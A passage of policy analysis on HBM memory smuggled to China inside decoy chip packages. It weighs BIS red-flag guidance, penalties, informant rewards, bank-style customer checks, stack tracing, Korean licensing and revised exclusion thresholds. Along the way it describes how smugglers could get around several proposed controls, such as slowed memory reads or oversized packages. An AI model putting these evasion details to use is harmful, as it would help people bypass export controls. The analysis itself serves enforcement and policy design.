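AI Frontiers proposed that BIS send chipmakers, packaging firms and vendors "red flag" warnings about orders that would leave HBM easy to remove after export. Once BIS published such a warning, a packaging firm in Taiwan could no longer defend itself by saying that BIS had never described this method.

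BIS would not need a new rule for this. When it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it put out guidance on common diversion tactics, with warning signs for data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. A new rule can also take effect quickly. The red flags in the December 2024 rule applied from 2 December, the day BIS released it (Federal Register, 2024).

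Whether a warning would stop the reported route depends on what it tells people to look for. Faraday's packages allegedly had weak solder that made the memory easy to remove. The workshops in the November reports ruin many stacks while prising them off, so some of the newer packages may well use ordinary solder. A firm checking only for weak solder would miss those. The mismatch between a weak processor and top-grade memory is a better sign. An engineer who notices it can ask who will use the processor and ask to see that customer's order.

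Some of the burden would fall on honest companies. Some networking chips and programmable chips use HBM to hold large amounts of data in transit while doing little arithmetic, so their specifications somewhat resemble those of decoys. A red flag only obliges the supplier to ask questions, and a real chip designer can answer them by naming a customer or showing the circuit board that the package goes into. But HBM3E is so scarce that a supplier may prefer to drop a small customer and sell to someone who needs no checking. BIS could reduce that risk by specifying what evidence it would accept.

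Guidance could also explain what "dominant function" means, which goes beyond what AI Frontiers proposed. BIS used guidance this way on 31 May 2026, when it clarified that its licence rules for AI chips apply to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*. A similar notice could state that processing is not the dominant function of a package whose processor has no plausible buyer. A court might still disagree with BIS's reading, but few packaging firms would want to be the test case.

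### Investigations and informants

AI Frontiers also wanted BIS to find and punish companies that had knowingly supplied such packages, which it can do under existing law. One weakness is that the penalties are small. In February 2026 the US toolmaker Applied Materials paid $252 million over illegal shipments of chipmaking equipment to China through South Korea. The Commerce Department called it the second-largest penalty ever for an export-control violation, yet it came to at most about 2.5% of a year's profit. The French bank BNP Paribas paid about $9 billion in 2014 for breaking US financial sanctions, and its net profit fell by 97%. 정 (2026), in *젠슨 황 후폭풍 어디까지*, a Korean summary of Washington Post reporting, made this comparison and added that the Commerce Department has been asking Congress to raise the maximum penalty.

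Larger fines would worry a packaging firm or a distributor, but they would matter less to the smuggler in the November reports, who already plans to sell most of his stake.

Informants could help more, because the hardest thing to prove about a decoy is that nobody wants its processor. Customs papers won't show that, but an engineer at the packaging firm or a broker in Shenzhen might know it. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants out of the penalties the government collected. AI Frontiers called for large rewards and anonymous reporting channels.

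If rewards depend on penalties, an informant may get nothing for reporting a shell company in Hong Kong that has no money to collect. Informants would do better to report a supplier with money, which is also the kind of target BIS can reach. Rival smugglers would also have a motive to come forward.

BIS needs staff to follow up the tips. AI Frontiers urged Congress to grant the president's request of $303 million for the agency, a 60% increase, which implies that its budget was then about $190 million. More staff would help with every measure that relies on enforcement, but would not settle what the exclusion means.

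### The defence bill

Congress was already considering export controls before the smuggling story appeared. In late October, White House officials gave congressional staff their views on measures that might go into the annual defence bill, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. 서울신문's *美의회 초당적 ‘칩 통제’ 꺼냈다* (2026) reported on 13 November that lawmakers wanted to include three bills:

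- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over sales of advanced AI chips;
- the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of checking where exported chips are;
- the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment.

The newspaper expected the legislative package to affect Samsung and SK hynix mainly through the equipment they bring into their Chinese plants. It is unclear whether any of the three bills covers HBM inside a chip package. Location checks would work poorly for this trade in any case, because a stack cannot transmit its location without a processor, and the workshops throw the processor away.

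Tighter limits on equipment could help smugglers if they are passed without measures against smuggling. If CXMT cannot buy the tools it needs, China will make less HBM of its own, and Korean stacks will sell for more in Shenzhen. AI Frontiers supports such limits and wants CXMT added to the Entity List, but it presented both proposals together with measures against smuggling.

Edward Fishman, a former State Department sanctions official whom 정 quoted, expected more export-control laws to pass but said the Justice and Commerce departments would ultimately have to enforce them.

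### Liability on the model of banking

On 22 November Bong Young-shik, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, told the South Korean news channel YTN that US officials were discussing whether to make chip companies responsible for illegal exports under rules modelled on banking law. EconoTimes' *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap* (2026), the available account of the interview, does not name the officials or include a draft of the rules. Bong also cited the Financial Times, but for allegations about how Chinese intelligence had obtained Nvidia chips, not for the discussions. According to Stanciuc's *Alice Huang chip network* (2026), the newspaper reported on the people and shell companies behind the trade.

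The idea most likely came from remarks by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November amid questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US agents suspected Megaspeed of smuggling some of them into China, which it denies. On 13 November Bessent said the real question was whether Nvidia knew its client (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent says anyone at Nvidia should answer for chips reaching China*). On 15 November he said that if Nvidia were a bank, the federal bank regulator would already have stepped in and many executives would be gone (Ma, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says if Nvidia was a bank*).

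Bessent drew this comparison without proposing a law. On 20 November he said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, came closer to a proposal when he told the Washington Post that banks had taken time to build strong compliance systems and that advanced chips needed something similar.

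None of them discussed memory, but the model would fit memory fairly well. A bank has to find out who owns a new customer and what the customer does, watch for odd transactions and report them. Samsung or SK hynix would have to do the same for a small design firm that wanted HBM3E, including finding out who buys its processors. The duty would also have to cover distributors, because otherwise a smuggler could order through one and the memory maker would check only the distributor.

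Geraghty (2026), in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, argued on 4 December that existing law already required Nvidia to know its buyers. If so, better enforcement might be enough. But liability under export law depends largely on what a company knew or had reason to know, whereas a bank can be punished for poor controls without proof that it knew about a particular crime. Under bank-style rules, investigators could question a memory maker's failure to check a decoy firm even if the maker saw nothing suspicious in the firm's order.

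Requiring HBM sellers to check their customers would probably do more against the reported route than any warning, since the checks would happen before the smuggler had any memory to package. The requirement would need a new rule and very likely a new law, and US officials would have to decide how far to impose it on Korean companies. Those companies could reasonably complain about the cost, although a seller of HBM has far fewer customers to check than a bank does. Small, legitimate chip designers have more to fear, because memory makers could stop selling to them, just as banks often close the accounts of customers who are expensive to check.

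Nvidia's board announced on 17 November that it would set up a committee of independent directors, outside experts and lawyers to oversee export compliance. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises exporters to tighten their customer checks and hire US laboratories that can test the memory inside a package if they want licences under the January 2026 policy. Samsung and SK hynix could adopt both the tighter checks and the testing for unfamiliar buyers without waiting for the US government to act.

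Any tougher system could provoke China to retaliate. China answered the 2025 rule on affiliates by restricting rare earth exports, and the two governments then agreed a truce that suspended both measures. Daniel Bahar of the consultancy Rock Creek Global Advisors told the Post that China's response was the biggest question. Customer checks in Seoul and Taipei have the advantage of being less provocative than new sanctions on Chinese companies.

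### Tracing stacks and licensing them in South Korea

Two other measures follow from the way the trade works. They are inferences, not proposals by a named body.

A memory maker could record the serial number and buyer of every stack, and require packaging firms to report which package each stack went into. If a teardown then found a Korean stack in a Huawei chip, investigators could trace it to the firm that ordered it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires a count of stacks under its licence exception for HBM, and it gave shipments under that exception their own code, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). Tracing would continue the count past the packaging firm. It would not stop a first shipment, but a design firm whose stacks kept turning up in Huawei chips would not get many more. Memory makers could start this through their sales contracts, but they may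 not want to, because the records could be used as evidence against them.

South Korea could require a licence for bare HBM by adding it to the list of strategic items, perhaps in the update the trade ministry proposed in July 2026. The ministry could give established buyers standing approval and review only new ones. A decoy firm would then face a government review before receiving any memory. Customs would need more specialists, and smugglers could turn to Micron's HBM unless the United States imposed a similar check.

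Public debate in both countries has been about other things. The 세계일보 editorial *엔비디아 사태 보면서도 산업스파이방지법 방치할 텐가* (12 November 2026) used the Nvidia affair to call for a South Korean law against industrial spies. Like the country's existing laws on chip technology, such a law would do little about the smuggling of finished memory stacks.

### Rewording the exclusion

BIS could also change the wording of the rule that makes the decoys worth building. The two possible changes below are inferences from the rule, not published proposals.

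The stricter version would exclude HBM from 3A090.c only when the package containing it is controlled under 3A090.a or 3A090.b. BIS justified the exclusion by saying that controls on the larger product were enough, and this change would ensure that those controls always exist. A decoy package would count as memory and need a licence for export to Hong Kong. It would also fall under the advanced-computing foreign direct product rule, so BIS would have clear authority over a package made in Taiwan.

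BIS would at the same time have to tell exporters to calculate density using the area of the stack. Otherwise a smuggler could get around the new wording by using a big enough package.

Under the stricter version, makers of slow chips that really need HBM would have to get a licence for every sale to China. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese buyers unless it agreed to review such chips case by case, as it has done for some AI processors since January.

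A milder version would set a minimum amount of processing for each unit of memory bandwidth. BIS already uses both measures in its January licensing policy. The test might be:

TPP ÷ total memory bandwidth in GB/s ≥ 1.4

The decoy in the earlier example scores 0.07 and fails, while a chip at the ceiling of the January policy scores 3.2 and passes. With a minimum of 1.4, a processor paired with one full-speed HBM3E stack would need a TPP of about 1,650 to pass, just above the point where the processor controls can begin to apply. With a minimum of 0.5, a TPP of 590 would be enough, so the smuggler could order a faster decoy that is still below that point.

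Even a threshold of 1.4 leaves some room for evasion. A chip with a TPP of 1,650 falls outside the processor controls if its performance is spread over enough silicon, and with stacks at $4,000, a smuggler might be willing to pay for such a chip. A smuggler could also slow the decoy's memory reads. The original decoy would score 1.7 and pass if it read its memory at a twenty-fifth of the rated speed, so BIS would have to use the stack's rated bandwidth rather than the speed at which the package runs it.

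The chip industry has shown some willingness to treat HBM as a special case. In March 2025, a month before the Faraday allegations became public, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US industry's trade body, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors from the foundry presumption, which would have exempted a typical decoy. As a fallback, it proposed limiting the exemption to chips without HBM or something equivalent. It also suggested letting prototypes through in batches of up to 600 bare dies per user. Any allowance for prototypes that include HBM should be much smaller, because 600 packages with one HBM3E stack each would be worth $2.4 million in Shenzhen.

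A broader objection is that Washington already lets a great deal of HBM into China legally. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200 and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). At six to eight stacks each, those chips would contain between 5.3 and 7 million stacks, although not every approval leads to a sale. AI Frontiers' answer is that the H200 policy is partly meant to keep Chinese customers away from Huawei, which works only if Huawei's chips stay worse. Smuggled HBM works against that aim by improving Huawei's processors, whereas the HBM in an H200 arrives with an American processor.

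The timing of new HBM controls would matter as much as their wording. AI Frontiers recommends that BIS give as little notice as possible, because Chinese buyers used the month before enforcement in 2024 to stock up. If BIS published a draft and waited for comments, smugglers would know roughly how long they had left. BIS could avoid that by issuing another interim final rule, but makers of legitimate chips would then have to comply before they could explain any problems it caused them.
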